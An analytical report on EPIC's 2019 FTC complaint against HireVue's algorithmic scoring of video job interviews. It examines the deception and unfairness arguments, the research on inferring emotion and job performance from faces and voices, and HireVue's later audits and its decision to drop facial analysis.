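# EPIC's 2019 FTC complaint against HireVue's AI scoring of video interviews

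## How did HireVue score candidates, and what did EPIC allege?

HireVue is a Utah company that sells video-interview software. Candidates record answers to an employer's questions on a phone or computer, and the employer can watch the recordings later. In 2014 HireVue added a paid extra, HireVue Assessments, which scored the recordings by algorithm. On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to halt that scoring, which used candidates' faces and voices as well as their words.

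EPIC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive trade practices. Private groups cannot sue under Section 5 and can only ask the FTC to act, so what EPIC called a complaint was really a petition, and it opened no case. The FTC has taken no public action on it since. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it would stop analysing faces, but it continued to score speech.

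### One assessment, from the question to the tier

Most of what outsiders know about the 2019 product comes from what HireVue executives told the Washington Post that October. Harwell (2019), in *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, also reported the views of employers, candidates and critics. HireVue declined to allow an independent audit of the system at the time, so the executives' description relies on the company's word.

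The employer chose the questions, about half a dozen for a standard 30-minute assessment. The software showed them on a screen, recorded the candidate's answers, and measured the candidate's words, voice and face. Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, said this produced up to 500,000 data points. Half an hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 54,000 frames, so only ten measurements per frame would exceed that figure.

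The software measured "Facial Action Units", a psychology term for small movements of particular muscles. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, later gave SHRM, the human-resources association, two examples: smiling and furrowing the brow. The software used such movements to estimate things like how excited a person seemed about a task or how they might behave around angry customers. Mondragon told Harwell that facial movements could make up 29 percent of a score, with the rest based on words and tone of voice. *In re HireVue*, EPIC's page on the case, attributes a range of 10 to 30 percent to the company. In an undated public statement, HireVue called expressions "a very small percentage" of the characteristics its models reviewed. These accounts can both be true, since a few characteristics out of thousands can still account for much of a score, but a candidate who read only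 the statement would have underestimated how much facial movements could matter.

To relate these measurements to job performance, HireVue used data from the employer's current staff. Workers already doing the job, "from high to low achievers", sat the same assessment, according to Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer. HireVue matched each worker's responses with that worker's record, such as sales quotas met or the speed of resolving customers' calls, and built a model from the patterns associated with good records. It then used the model to score new candidates. A high score therefore meant that the candidate looked and sounded like people who had done well at that company.

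EPIC described the training data as coming from "top performers", which is not quite what Larsen said, since a model also needs data on poor performers to learn the difference. The underlying concern still applies, because the model reflects whom the employer hired in the past and what it counted as good work. HireVue acknowledged that an algorithm can inherit human bias in this way. It said it tested the data going into a model and the scores coming out for differences between groups, removed any factor that contributed to bias, then retrained the model and tested it again.

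The employer received a report card on traits such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability", which HireVue defined as coping with irritable customers or co-workers. The software used these ratings to sort candidates into high, medium and low tiers by likelihood of success. Recruiters could still pursue people in the bottom tier, but several told Harwell they mostly focused on the candidates the system ranked highest. Sarah Smart, who ran recruitment at Hilton, said recruiters rarely needed to look further.

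Candidates did not learn their score or tier, or what had counted against them. Larsen called the scores "not relevant" to candidates. HireVue itself did not always know how the system had decided who was a likely top performer. Nicolette Vartuli, a University of Connecticut student who did not get an investment-banking job after an assessment, could only guess whether she had talked too loudly or used too few big words.

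### Seven hundred customers or one hundred?

EPIC's filing contains a mistake about scale. By Harwell's count, more than 700 companies had used HireVue's video software, for nearly 12 million interviews. A much smaller group of more than 100 employers had used the AI assessments, on over a million job seekers. HireVue's statement also says that the video platform hosts interviews without AI analysis and that only some of its customers bought the assessments. The two products are easy to confuse. Goldman Sachs first told the Post that it used the assessments, then corrected itself because it used only the video software.

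EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) refers to "700 companies" that rely on the assessments, but that figure is for a more widely used HireVue product. The complaint uses it to show both how many people the scoring harmed and how hard the scoring was to escape. The error inflates the number of employers about sevenfold. It does not defeat the argument, because a million scored candidates is still a large group, but it matters to whether a job seeker could simply apply elsewhere.

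### Did HireVue deceive candidates about facial recognition?

Facial recognition commonly means identifying a person by their face. Facial analysis means measuring a face to infer something about the person, such as age, mood or, in HireVue's case, fitness for a job. In Nextgov's *Decoding distinctions in biometrics* (2024), a representative of Yoti, which sells facial analysis, explains that recognition systems link an image to a specific identity, while analysis systems sort images by a characteristic without identifying the person. Vendors have an obvious interest in this distinction, but it is real, and HireVue used analysis rather than recognition.

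EPIC's deception charge depends on rejecting that usage. The group quoted an FTC definition under which facial recognition also covers "technologies that analyze facial geometry to predict demographic characteristics, expression, or emotions". HireVue analysed facial expressions but told candidates that it did not use facial recognition. EPIC argued that this denial was false under the FTC's definition, and that HireVue lacked the "reasonable basis" that the FTC expects a company to have for its claims.

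The FTC had used the term "facial recognition" broadly. When it released a staff report on the technology in 2012, it listed assessing viewers' emotions among the uses. But the report was guidance for companies, and the FTC said then that any recommendations going beyond existing law were not a template for enforcement. The agency's definition also does not settle how an ordinary job candidate understands the term, which is closer to the question in a deception case.

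The full wording of HireVue's denial makes EPIC's charge even harder to establish. The complaint quotes the whole sentence, which says that the company "does not use facial recognition technology or track facial features for identity recognition purposes". If the last four words qualify the whole sentence, HireVue was denying only that it identified people, which appears to have been true. If they qualify only the tracking of features, HireVue was flatly denying that it used facial recognition. EPIC's case page encourages the second reading by ending the quotation after "technology".

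HireVue's public statement contains nearly the same sentence, but in the next one HireVue admits that its assessments "do use expression recognition technology" to study facial expressions. Anyone who read both sentences knew that the software examined faces. The statement probably predates the complaint, since it counts seven million interviews, while Harwell reported nearly 12 million.

EPIC would have had a better case if it had concentrated on candidates who read only the first sentence, that the company does not use facial recognition. Those candidates might well have concluded that their face did not count toward their score. Whether that would be deception depends on what HireVue showed candidates and when, which EPIC's argument about definitions does not address. Under FTC law, a deceptive claim is actionable only if it is material to consumers' decisions to buy or use a product (Fair,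 2019). The omission could plausibly have mattered to candidates, since several told Harwell that they had refused the interview.

EPIC also cited the FTC's July 2019 charge that Facebook had deceived users about facial recognition, a charge that followed a 2018 complaint from EPIC and other groups. The Facebook case is only loosely comparable, for two reasons. Facebook's software matched faces to people, and Facebook was already under a 2011 FTC order that forbade it to misrepresent users' control over their data, whereas EPIC cited no such order against HireVue.

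Later FTC policy gives a little support to both HireVue and EPIC. The 2023 *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information* distinguishes recognition from technologies that infer traits or aptitudes, but it also warns companies against half-truths about how they use biometric data. The statement is not binding, and it was still on the FTC's website in January 2026, although Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, the commissioners who issued it, had left.

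### Was the scoring unfair?

A practice can be unfair without being deceptive. To be unfair, it must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. HireVue did not respond to the Post's requests for comment on the complaint, so this account of its position relies on interviews its executives had already given and its general statement on bias.

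EPIC alleged that HireVue injured candidates' privacy by collecting their biometric data and analysing it in secret, so that they could not know what they were consenting to. It also alleged financial injury, from lost jobs and the cost of looking for others. EPIC described candidates as people seeking "to contract" with employers, presumably because the statute protects consumers, but the buyers of HireVue's product were employers.

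On livelihood, HireVue answered that people, not software, made the hiring decision, and that the score was only one piece of support for it. Larsen added that when 1,000 people apply for one job, 999 will be turned down with or without AI. That is true, but the complaint is about how those 999 are chosen. HireVue also said that the candidates with the top scores move on to interviews with a person, which undercuts its point about human decisions, because the score could end everyone else's application. EPIC lacked evidence that the scores were wrong, or more wrong than the recruiters and résumé screens they replaced. It alleged that HireVue had not ensured accuracy, reliability or validity (the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a predictor of job performance). In 2019, prominent researchers doubted that a face or voice could predict performance at all.

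EPIC also included bias in the injury it alleged. It called the results "biased, unprovable and not replicable", and warned that the system could mark people down for their race, sex, sexual orientation or neurological differences. LexBlog's summary of the thirteen-page filing mentions research in which software rated black faces as angrier than white ones, and a concern that people with autism or Parkinson's disease would lose points for their eye contact or rate of speech. These are good reasons to test a product, but they are not results from HireVue's models. HireVue replied in general terms that it used "world-class bias testing" and that its models did not take age, gender or race into account. The second claim is less reassuring than it seems, because a model with no field for race can still be influenced by something that varies with race, such as an accent. That is presumably why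 HireVue tested for group differences.

The FTC no longer accepts the legal basis for this part of the complaint. In August 2026, the agency announced in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* that it will bring no discrimination claims under Section 5, because it says the section does not cover discrimination.

EPIC had a stronger argument on avoidability. It said candidates could not opt out of the assessment and still be considered, and had no meaningful way to challenge a score they never saw. HireVue's public defence barely addresses this, and its advice to candidates was to do what felt most natural. Some of Harwell's interviewees did refuse, but refusing meant losing the chance at the job. The inflated count of 700 employers somewhat weakens EPIC's case, because candidates had more places to apply if only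 about 100 employers used the assessment. But the national total may not be the right measure, since candidates in one trade in one city may have had few alternatives. Sheikh Ahmed, a 25-year-old in Queens who applied for teller jobs at banks around New York, received eight HireVue assessment offers, all scheduled for the same day.

EPIC claimed that HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose for collecting the data and that other, long-established ways of evaluating candidates were available. The first claim goes too far, because employers reported benefits. Hilton's executives credited the automated interviews with cutting the average time to hire from six weeks to five days. Unilever reported saving 100,000 hours of interviewing and about $1 million a year, along with a rise of about 16 percent in what it called diversity hires. HireVue also argued that the assessment spared candidates a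 separate multiple-choice test and that human interviewers are biased and inconsistent.

It is less clear how far these benefits count under the statute. The savings went mostly to employers, though candidates gain something from a quicker answer and would gain a good deal from a wider pool of hires. The figures came from HireVue and its customers, and they do not separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of recorded video, which saves time even when a person watches all of it. HireVue asserted in a statement that its approach had "been proven" more accurate than human evaluators at predicting performance, but it did not name a study, and the FTC could have requested one in an investigation.

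### The appeal to AI principles

EPIC devoted much of its unfairness argument to two sets of principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and the United States endorsed them. They call for AI systems to be transparent and robust, for their operators to be accountable, and for people harmed by a decision to be able to understand and contest it. The Universal Guidelines for AI date from a 2018 meeting of privacy regulators in Brussels, and more than 250 experts and 60 organisations supported them. These guidelines go further and would give every individual access to the factors and logic behind an AI decision.

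HireVue's product fit poorly with both principles. Candidates received no score or explanation, so they had nothing to contest. If the principles were law, EPIC would have had a good case, at least on transparency. Because they are not, EPIC cited them as public policy. Its case page states that the FTC "is expected to consider" established public policies when it judges unfairness, and that the OECD principles qualify.

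Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), which Fair quotes, the FTC "may consider" established public policies along with all other evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for a finding of unfairness. Congress added this limit in 1994, after a period in which the FTC had read its powers very broadly. The FTC had already moved in the same direction with its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, which calls unjustified consumer injury the primary focus of the Act. A breach of the OECD principles could therefore support a case that already showed injury, but it could not substitute for proof of injury, where EPIC's evidence was weakest. It is doubtful that the Universal Guidelines count as established public policy at all, since experts and organisations back them but EPIC named no government that does.

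### What EPIC asked for, and what the FTC did

EPIC wanted an investigation and an injunction. According to Bloomberg Law, it asked the FTC to halt HireVue's scoring of applicants until the company made "substantial changes in business practices", and to make it publish the algorithm behind its assessments. The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019) reports that EPIC also wanted the criteria made public. The halt would have covered the scoring of words and voices as well as faces, and publishing the algorithm would have exposed what HireVue regarded as trade secrets.

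An FTC spokeswoman confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the agency had received the complaint but declined to comment further. When HireVue dropped facial analysis fourteen months later, EPIC (2021) still described the company as "facing" the complaint and reported no action by the FTC. In August 2026, EPIC's case page listed the complaint and the two sets of AI principles under legal documents, but no FTC order, settlement or reply.

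The FTC did not have to respond to EPIC's complaint. Under the FTC Act, which Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019) reproduces, the agency starts a proceeding by issuing its own complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law and a proceeding appears to be in the public interest. It can decline because it lacks evidence or has other priorities, and it does not have to give its reasons. FTC investigations are ordinarily confidential, so staff may have investigated HireVue and closed the file, or may never have opened one. Neither would be a finding on whether HireVue had violated Section 5.

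## Can a face or voice show who will do a job well?

EPIC alleged that HireVue had not ensured that its scores were accurate, reliable or valid. Using a face or voice to predict job performance involves three separate claims: that software can detect a facial movement or vocal feature, such as a lowered brow or a rise in pitch; that the movement or feature reveals an emotion or trait; and that the emotion or trait predicts how well the person will do the job. Software that detects every frown could still infer the wrong emotion, and a correctly inferred emotion could still be useless for hiring.

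### Detecting a facial movement

The Facial Action Units that HireVue measured belong to a coding system that the psychologists Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. The system numbers each visible facial movement. Unit 4 is a lowering of the brows, and unit 12 is a pull at the corners of the lips. The system only describes movements, so a coder can record unit 4 without concluding that the person is angry.

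*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that software coding these movements agrees with expert human coders more than 90 percent of the time when people pose in good light and face the camera. In a 2017 contest, 38 algorithms trained on a million images fell below 83 percent on pictures from everyday life. A webcam interview is somewhere in between, because the candidate faces the camera but does not hold a pose. Larsen told Harwell that HireVue had used the "most deep and diverse data set of facial action units available", which describes the training data but gives no error rate.

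### Inferring an emotion from a face

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who studies emotion, wrote the 2019 review with four other scientists, including a specialist in computer vision. According to Harwell, they assessed more than 1,000 papers. They tested what they call the common view, that particular facial expressions signal particular emotions, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. They concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, by far the most studied emotions. Some of the studies provoke an emotion, for instance with a film clip, and record how people's faces move. Others show people a face and ask what that person is feeling.

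The reviewers set four tests for whether a facial expression shows an emotion. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific sign if people rarely scowl when they are not angry. It is generalizable if both hold across studies, situations and cultures. It is valid if the people being studied really are angry. Researchers almost never establish this, because no measurement of the heart, skin or brain consistently distinguishes one emotion from another. Most studies rely instead on what participants report or on what the experimenter expects them to feel.

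The evidence for reliability was weak. The reviewers drew on a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, of 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes, though this varied from 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion. The strength of the expression and the measure of emotion had an average correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced the type of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. Whether fighters were interacting with an audience predicted that smile better than how happy they felt did.

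Most studies did not report specificity, and for a hiring tool this may be the bigger problem. As an invented example, suppose candidates are angry in 20 of every 1,000 moments of interview and scowl in 22 percent of those, but also scowl in 5 percent of the other 980 because they are concentrating or confused. That makes about 4 angry scowls and 49 others, so software that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about more than nine in ten scowls.

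Barrett and colleagues concluded that current technology "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions". But they suggested that many weak signals could together identify an emotion if researchers measured the same person repeatedly and took the situation into account. HireVue also combined many signals, but it had half an hour of video per candidate and compared that candidate with other people.

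The review is limited evidence against HireVue. It did not test the company's software, and it covered temporary emotions rather than the lasting traits HireVue rated, such as "willingness to learn". Its main figures are about how faces relate to feelings, not to job performance.

Some researchers defend a closer link between face and feeling. They hold that each basic emotion has a typical expression, and they attribute much of the variation in expressions to social rules about what to show or to people suppressing what they feel. Barrett and colleagues replied that the variation goes well beyond what these would explain. Even if the defenders are right, a face would be a poor guide to feeling in a job interview, because candidates have good reason to control their expressions. Vartuli, the student who did not get the banking job, told Harwell that she had smiled "often and wide" to impress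 the software.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) offers a stronger reply, based on an experiment in North America, Europe and Japan in which software analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, a much richer range than six stereotyped faces. But individuals differed widely, which makes the finding less useful to an employer, who has to judge each applicant separately.

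Other recent work favours Barrett's side. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors posed for detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions and portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Researchers also disagree about how to count emotions. Cowen and Keltner, who find many distinct ones, asked people to sort their reactions to 2,185 short videos into 34 categories. According to *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025), critics including Barrett object that the statistical method favours the categories the researchers started with. An ally of these critics wrote that paper, so it is not neutral.

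The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In the preamble, legislators cited these systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues had listed.

### Predicting performance without reading emotion

A facial movement could predict performance even if it revealed nothing about emotion. If salespeople who smile at a webcam tend to sell more, an employer can use smiles to predict sales without knowing what anyone feels. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, separate whether an expression matches a feeling from how other people respond to it. A hotel guest may well respond to a receptionist's smile whether or not the receptionist is happy. *Opportunities and Challenges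 for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* (2020) treats automated face analysis as a search for patterns in data and is cautiously optimistic about its use outside the laboratory.

I think this is the best argument for what HireVue did, and Barrett's review does not answer it.

Predicting job performance from faces and voices without interpreting them depends on statistical evidence. HireVue took far more measurements per interview than it had employees to learn from, so some facial measurements would match sales records by chance. A model therefore has to predict accurately for people it was not trained on, including people whose faces move differently because of culture or a neurological condition. HireVue also went beyond prediction by giving employers ratings of candidates' traits, which are accurate only if the faces and voices were interpreted correctly.

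### What Landers found in HireVue's data

HireVue hired Richard Landers, an industrial-organizational psychologist, to audit its assessments against professional standards. His report, *IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (2020), contains the company's best evidence that its scores predicted anything.

Across 20 studies with 83,569 people, HireVue's scores had a mean correlation of 0.47 with outcomes such as job performance and turnover. Results ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people's outcomes that the scores account for, which is about 22 percent for a correlation of 0.47. At the ends of the range, the shares are about 6 and 40 percent. The figures are "uncorrected", so HireVue had not adjusted them for errors in the outcome measures or for the missing records of rejected candidates. Such adjustments usually raise a correlation.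 A correlation of 0.47 would be a strong result for a hiring test, if it holds up.

Landers also reported on reliability, which in testing means consistency. When people took an assessment of the same competency twice, about 37 days apart on average, their two scores correlated at 0.72. This figure comes from 181,610 assessments, and Landers judged that it met accepted standards. A test needs some consistency to be valid, but a consistent test can still be invalid. Shoe size, for example, would measure nearly the same every month but wouldn't help predict who can sell insurance.

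The third figure measures agreement between the people whose ratings trained the software. In 2019 Larsen had described models built on the job records of an employer's own staff, but the standard models that Landers examined were trained on evaluators' ratings. The evaluators watched recorded answers and rated them for a competency such as composure, on a five-point scale from "Novice" to "Expert", and the software learned to predict their average rating. Agreement between evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Landers called this "a bit lower than desirable" and cited a figure of 0.84 from earlier research on structured interviews, though he noted that the two might not be comparable. A model trained this way can also reproduce the evaluators' errors, such as overrating confident speakers.

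Landers concluded that HireVue "reaches or exceeds industry standards for the creation of high-stakes assessments" and reported finding no weakness that critically undermined its approach. He based this on 18 hours of meetings and reading, using material that HireVue supplied, and warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as that material. HireVue also commented on a draft.

Landers's most important reservation about the 0.47 is that HireVue gave the outcomes in the 20 studies simple labels, such as "job performance", without describing them in enough depth. A supervisor's rating, a sales total and a resignation are very different outcomes to predict. Two further studies, for a large non-profit, found correlations of 0.50 to 0.60 with human evaluators' scores, not with job performance. A before-and-after comparison at a cosmetics retailer found higher sales after it introduced HireVue's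 product, but did not rule out a stronger economy as the cause.

These figures all describe whole assessments, so even if the 0.47 were sound, it would not show whether the facial measurements had improved the predictions, worsened them or made no difference.

### How 29 percent can become 0.25 percent

*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reports that, according to HireVue's Zuloaga, nonverbal data added about 0.25 percent to a model's predictive power in most cases and 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. "Nonverbal" can cover tone of voice as well as the face, so the face alone may have added even less.

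These figures measure something different from the 29 percent that Mondragon gave in 2019, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Mondragon was describing how much of the score came from the face, while Zuloaga was describing how much worse the predictions would be without the nonverbal data. A measure can make up a large share of the score and add nothing to the prediction if it mostly repeats what another measure provides.

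A facial measure can correlate with job performance and still add nothing to a prediction based on language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a facial measure correlates 0.30 with performance, a language measure correlates 0.50 with it, and the two measures correlate 0.60 with each other, perhaps because people who have a good answer look more at ease. The facial measure's overlap with language would then account for its entire correlation with performance (0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30). Language alone would account for 25 percent of the variance in performance, and adding the facial measure would not raise that figure.

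If the company puts the two measures on the same scale and weights the face at 29 percent and language at 71 percent, the combined score correlates about 0.48 with performance, slightly worse than the 0.50 from language alone. A candidate could lose the job because of the face measure, even though including it doesn't improve the prediction.

HireVue's real models may have behaved differently, and Kahn does not say which measure of predictive power the 0.25 percent refers to. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, wrote that advances in language processing had greatly increased the predictive power of words, so faces may have added more in 2019. Still, HireVue's own figures suggest that employers would have lost very little by leaving faces out, which helps EPIC's unfairness argument.

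### How well do the words alone predict?

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, tested models that used only transcripts of candidates' answers. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. The team left out facial data partly because earlier research had found larger group differences in models that used nonverbal behaviour, and lower accuracy on darker skin in some models that used facial images.

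The models' scores correlated 0.66 on average with human ratings of the same competency. Their correlation with job outcomes was 0.24 across five employers' samples, so they accounted for about 6 percent of the variance in those outcomes. Imitating a human rater is evidently much easier than predicting someone's work. Part of the gap may come from crude outcome measures, such as a three-question customer survey in one sample and a supervisor's rating on a three-point scale in another.

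The 0.24 is about half of the 0.47 that Landers reported. The 20 earlier studies may have included models built for a particular employer, or outcomes that were easier to predict, but their descriptions are too thin to tell. I would put more weight on the lower figure, because

Liff and colleagues described their samples and outcomes. A predictor this weak can still be useful to an employer who hires thousands of people, since small improvements add up, but it is a poor basis for confidence about any one candidate.

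Liff and colleagues found small differences in average scores between groups defined by gender, race or age. The differences were at most 0.14 standard deviations in the sample used to build the models and at most 0.20 in the employers' samples. The researchers had trained the models to keep such differences small, which made the models somewhat less accurate. They lacked candidates' own answers about gender, race and age for the model-building sample, so they used software to guess them from video thumbnails. An earlier study had found that software to be 87 percent accurate for race.

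### Voice, accent and transcription

Barrett's review is about faces, so it does not settle what a voice can show. Software can score speech by measuring its sound, such as pitch, loudness and pace, or by transcribing it and scoring the words.

Some evidence suggests that the sound of a voice matters to interviewers. In *Hire Me* (2014), a model based on nonverbal behaviour accounted for 36.2 percent of the variance in ratings of how hirable applicants seemed. The useful cues were the applicant's voice and the interviewer's visible behaviour, but a recorded interview has no interviewer to observe. Hirability ratings are also impressions, so if raters prefer fluent speakers with a familiar accent, a model will predict their ratings better by learning that preference, whether or not those speakers do better work.

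Research on personality has a similar problem. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, used words, voice and facial behaviour from 1,073 mock interviews to assess five broad personality traits. According to Liff and colleagues, the models that predicted interviewers' ratings of personality were twice as accurate as those that predicted interviewees' ratings of themselves.

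Tone and pace are especially risky measures for people with speech disorders. Someone who stutters may pause or repeat a sound for reasons unrelated to composure or knowledge. Landers noted that HireVue offered accommodations on request and recommended a different form of assessment when it could not make the test equitable. He wrote that the company thus avoided making claims about validity for people with disabilities. This policy is reasonable for candidates who ask, but a candidate who does not disclose a speech disorder gets a score that HireVue has not shown to be valid for them.

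HireVue has changed what it tells customers about voice. One undated help page lists voice tone, facial expressions, eye movements and speech rates among the things the assessment considers. Another version states that "only language-based data is scored". HireVue's current description, *Our science*, says that the software analyses the transcript, not tone of voice or facial expressions.

Scoring only the transcript removes tone as a direct input, but an accent can still affect the result if the software transcribes the candidate's words incorrectly. The models that Liff and colleagues built used the presence or absence of particular words and a language model's representation of the whole answer. If the transcription software turns "I led the team" into "I let the team", the model scores words the candidate didn't say. Word choice can also vary with age, gender, race and education, so even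 an accurate transcript is not neutral. The group comparisons by Landers and by Liff and colleagues covered race, gender and age. Average scores for those groups could look equal even if people with a particular accent or speech disorder lost points.

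## Why did HireVue drop facial analysis, and what did its audit show?

HireVue stopped building facial measurements into new scoring models in early 2020 but did not announce it until 12 January 2021. An outside audit did not lead to the change, although it was easy to assume so because the same press release carried the audit's results.

### The order of events

In 2019 HireVue set up an expert advisory board and named Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a University of Utah computer scientist known for his work on algorithmic bias, among its first four members. He reportedly left the same year. Alex Engler, a data scientist at the Brookings Institution, wrote in Fast Company that Venkatasubramanian "quit over [HireVue's] resistance to dropping video analysis" (*The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, 2021). The Washington Post's investigation and EPIC's complaint both date from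 autumn 2019.

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in March 2020, according to SHRM. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, carried out its audit in April and May. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (15 December 2020) lists the removal of facial features as a change that "began before audit".

The January announcement applied only to new models. HireVue was removing facial analysis from older models as each came up for its annual review. On that schedule, a model reviewed in February 2020, just before the change, could have kept scoring faces until February 2021. Engler pointed out that HireVue's algorithms had analysed millions of interviews in 2020, and that nobody outside the company knew how many of those still included facial analysis.

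### Little value, or too much criticism?

In the press release, HireVue (2021) said it had removed visual analysis "proactively", because better language processing meant that faces no longer added much to a score. It did not mention criticism in the release. But Kevin Parker, the chief executive, told VentureBeat in *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that the decision followed negative news coverage as well as an internal assessment. He said the benefit "wasn't enough to justify the concern it was causing".

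Parker's version is more believable than the press release, partly because it is less flattering to the company. It also fits HireVue's own figures, which show that nonverbal data contributed a fraction of a percent for most jobs. HireVue could easily drop a feature that contributed so little once it began to hurt the company's reputation, but might well have put up with the criticism if the feature had contributed a great deal.

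ORCAA's report adds two reasons unrelated to prediction. Facial scoring might make candidates uncomfortable, and the software might flag people with head or face coverings for human review more often than others. ORCAA said it was unclear whether such a review would help or hurt those candidates.

EPIC presented the change as coming from a company "facing" its complaint. The complaint came about four months before the March 2020 change and could have contributed to it, but so could the Post's article, the adviser's resignation or the Illinois law on AI video interviews, which took effect that January. HireVue's research on the value of faces also dates from early 2020, and the criticism may have prompted it. The audit came too late to have caused the change. The effect of EPIC's complaint can't be separated from that of the other events that winter by timing alone, and Parker spoke of press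 coverage and public concern rather than the FTC.

### How ORCAA carried out the audit

ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's product, pre-built assessments for hiring early-career candidates, including students on college campuses. The software scored recorded answers and psychometric games on eight competencies, such as dependability and problem solving, and ranked the candidates. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, a human reviewer considered the middle group, and the lowest-ranked were rejected. ORCAA gives this only as background, but it is hard to reconcile with HireVue's 2019 defence that people, not software, made the hiring decision, because the score seems to have decided the outcome for the lowest-ranked candidates.

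The auditor, ORCAA, began by interviewing people with a stake in the assessment, including HireVue's data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff, a customer, an AI fairness researcher and three organisations representing minority or neuro-atypical candidates. It asked them how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. ORCAA then put the answers into an "ethical matrix", a grid of stakeholders and their concerns, and went through it with HireVue to find the concerns that would be a "dealbreaker" for someone. HireVue then listed steps to investigate or fix each one.

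This approach can turn up problems that a check of the scores alone would miss, such as candidates who give up halfway and never receive a score. Its weakness is that much of the evidence comes from the company under audit. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* reports that ORCAA did not look at HireVue's code or at the data used to train its algorithms. Zuloaga said the company had not limited the auditors' access. In *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), from the trade newsletter HR Brew, she said ORCAA had asked for "multiple, specific analyses of the data and models" and received all of them. The two accounts are compatible if HireVue's staff ran the analyses and ORCAA read the results. ORCAA also wrote that it had accepted HireVue's word on which fixes were complete.

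In 2020, computer scientists at Northeastern University audited Pymetrics, a HireVue rival that assesses candidates through games. They spent three months examining its code and data and ran test attacks on the system. In TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*, Pymetrics chief executive Frida Polli contrasted this with ORCAA's audit of HireVue, saying that HireVue had answered questions and "nobody confirmed anything". Polli had a competing product to sell, and ORCAA did review documents on HireVue's testing, though that is a weaker check than rerunning the tests. The Northeastern audit also left a large gap because it did not check whether the games picked people who would be good at the job.

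### What ORCAA found

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also found that the models accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but this is not evidence that the scores predict job performance.

ORCAA described the tests that HireVue already ran for score gaps by gender, age, race and ethnicity. HireVue dropped variables that were both highly correlated with race, gender or age and "not very predictive" of the outcome. A variable that was correlated with race but did predict the outcome could presumably stay in, which qualifies the company's earlier claim to remove any factor that contributed to bias. HireVue often had no data on disability and religion, so ORCAA called the work on those groups "more exploratory".

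HireVue was still working with a transcription vendor to learn how accents might affect scores. It had compared native with non-native English speakers, but ORCAA's report does not give the result, and the company had not yet looked at regional accents.

ORCAA was also concerned about people who never complete an assessment. HireVue's past data contained "suggestive evidence" that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it. The data could not show who had been put off before starting. HireVue planned to survey job seekers to find out, and to write new instructions urging candidates to discuss alternatives with the employer beforehand.

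HireVue's software set aside about 5 percent of videos for a person to score because they contained too little for it to assess. The audit found that minority candidates gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", disproportionately often. As a result, their interviews also went to human reviewers disproportionately often. After the audit, HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and began scoring them by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often each group's interviews went to human review.

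It is hard to tell whether the candidates were better off, because ORCAA reports equal rates of referral but not how the candidates' chances changed. HireVue had introduced the human review out of concern that algorithmic scoring of thin answers could disadvantage some groups. An algorithm is unlikely to score an answer of "I don't know" well, and in this use case a low rank meant rejection. A human reviewer might or might not have been more lenient.

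### What the four-fifths rule leaves open

HireVue's main check for bias was the four-fifths rule from federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, a group has suffered adverse impact if its selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In an example ORCAA gives, 75 percent of men and 70 percent of women pass. The ratio of 0.70 to 0.75 is 0.93, which is above the 0.80 threshold.

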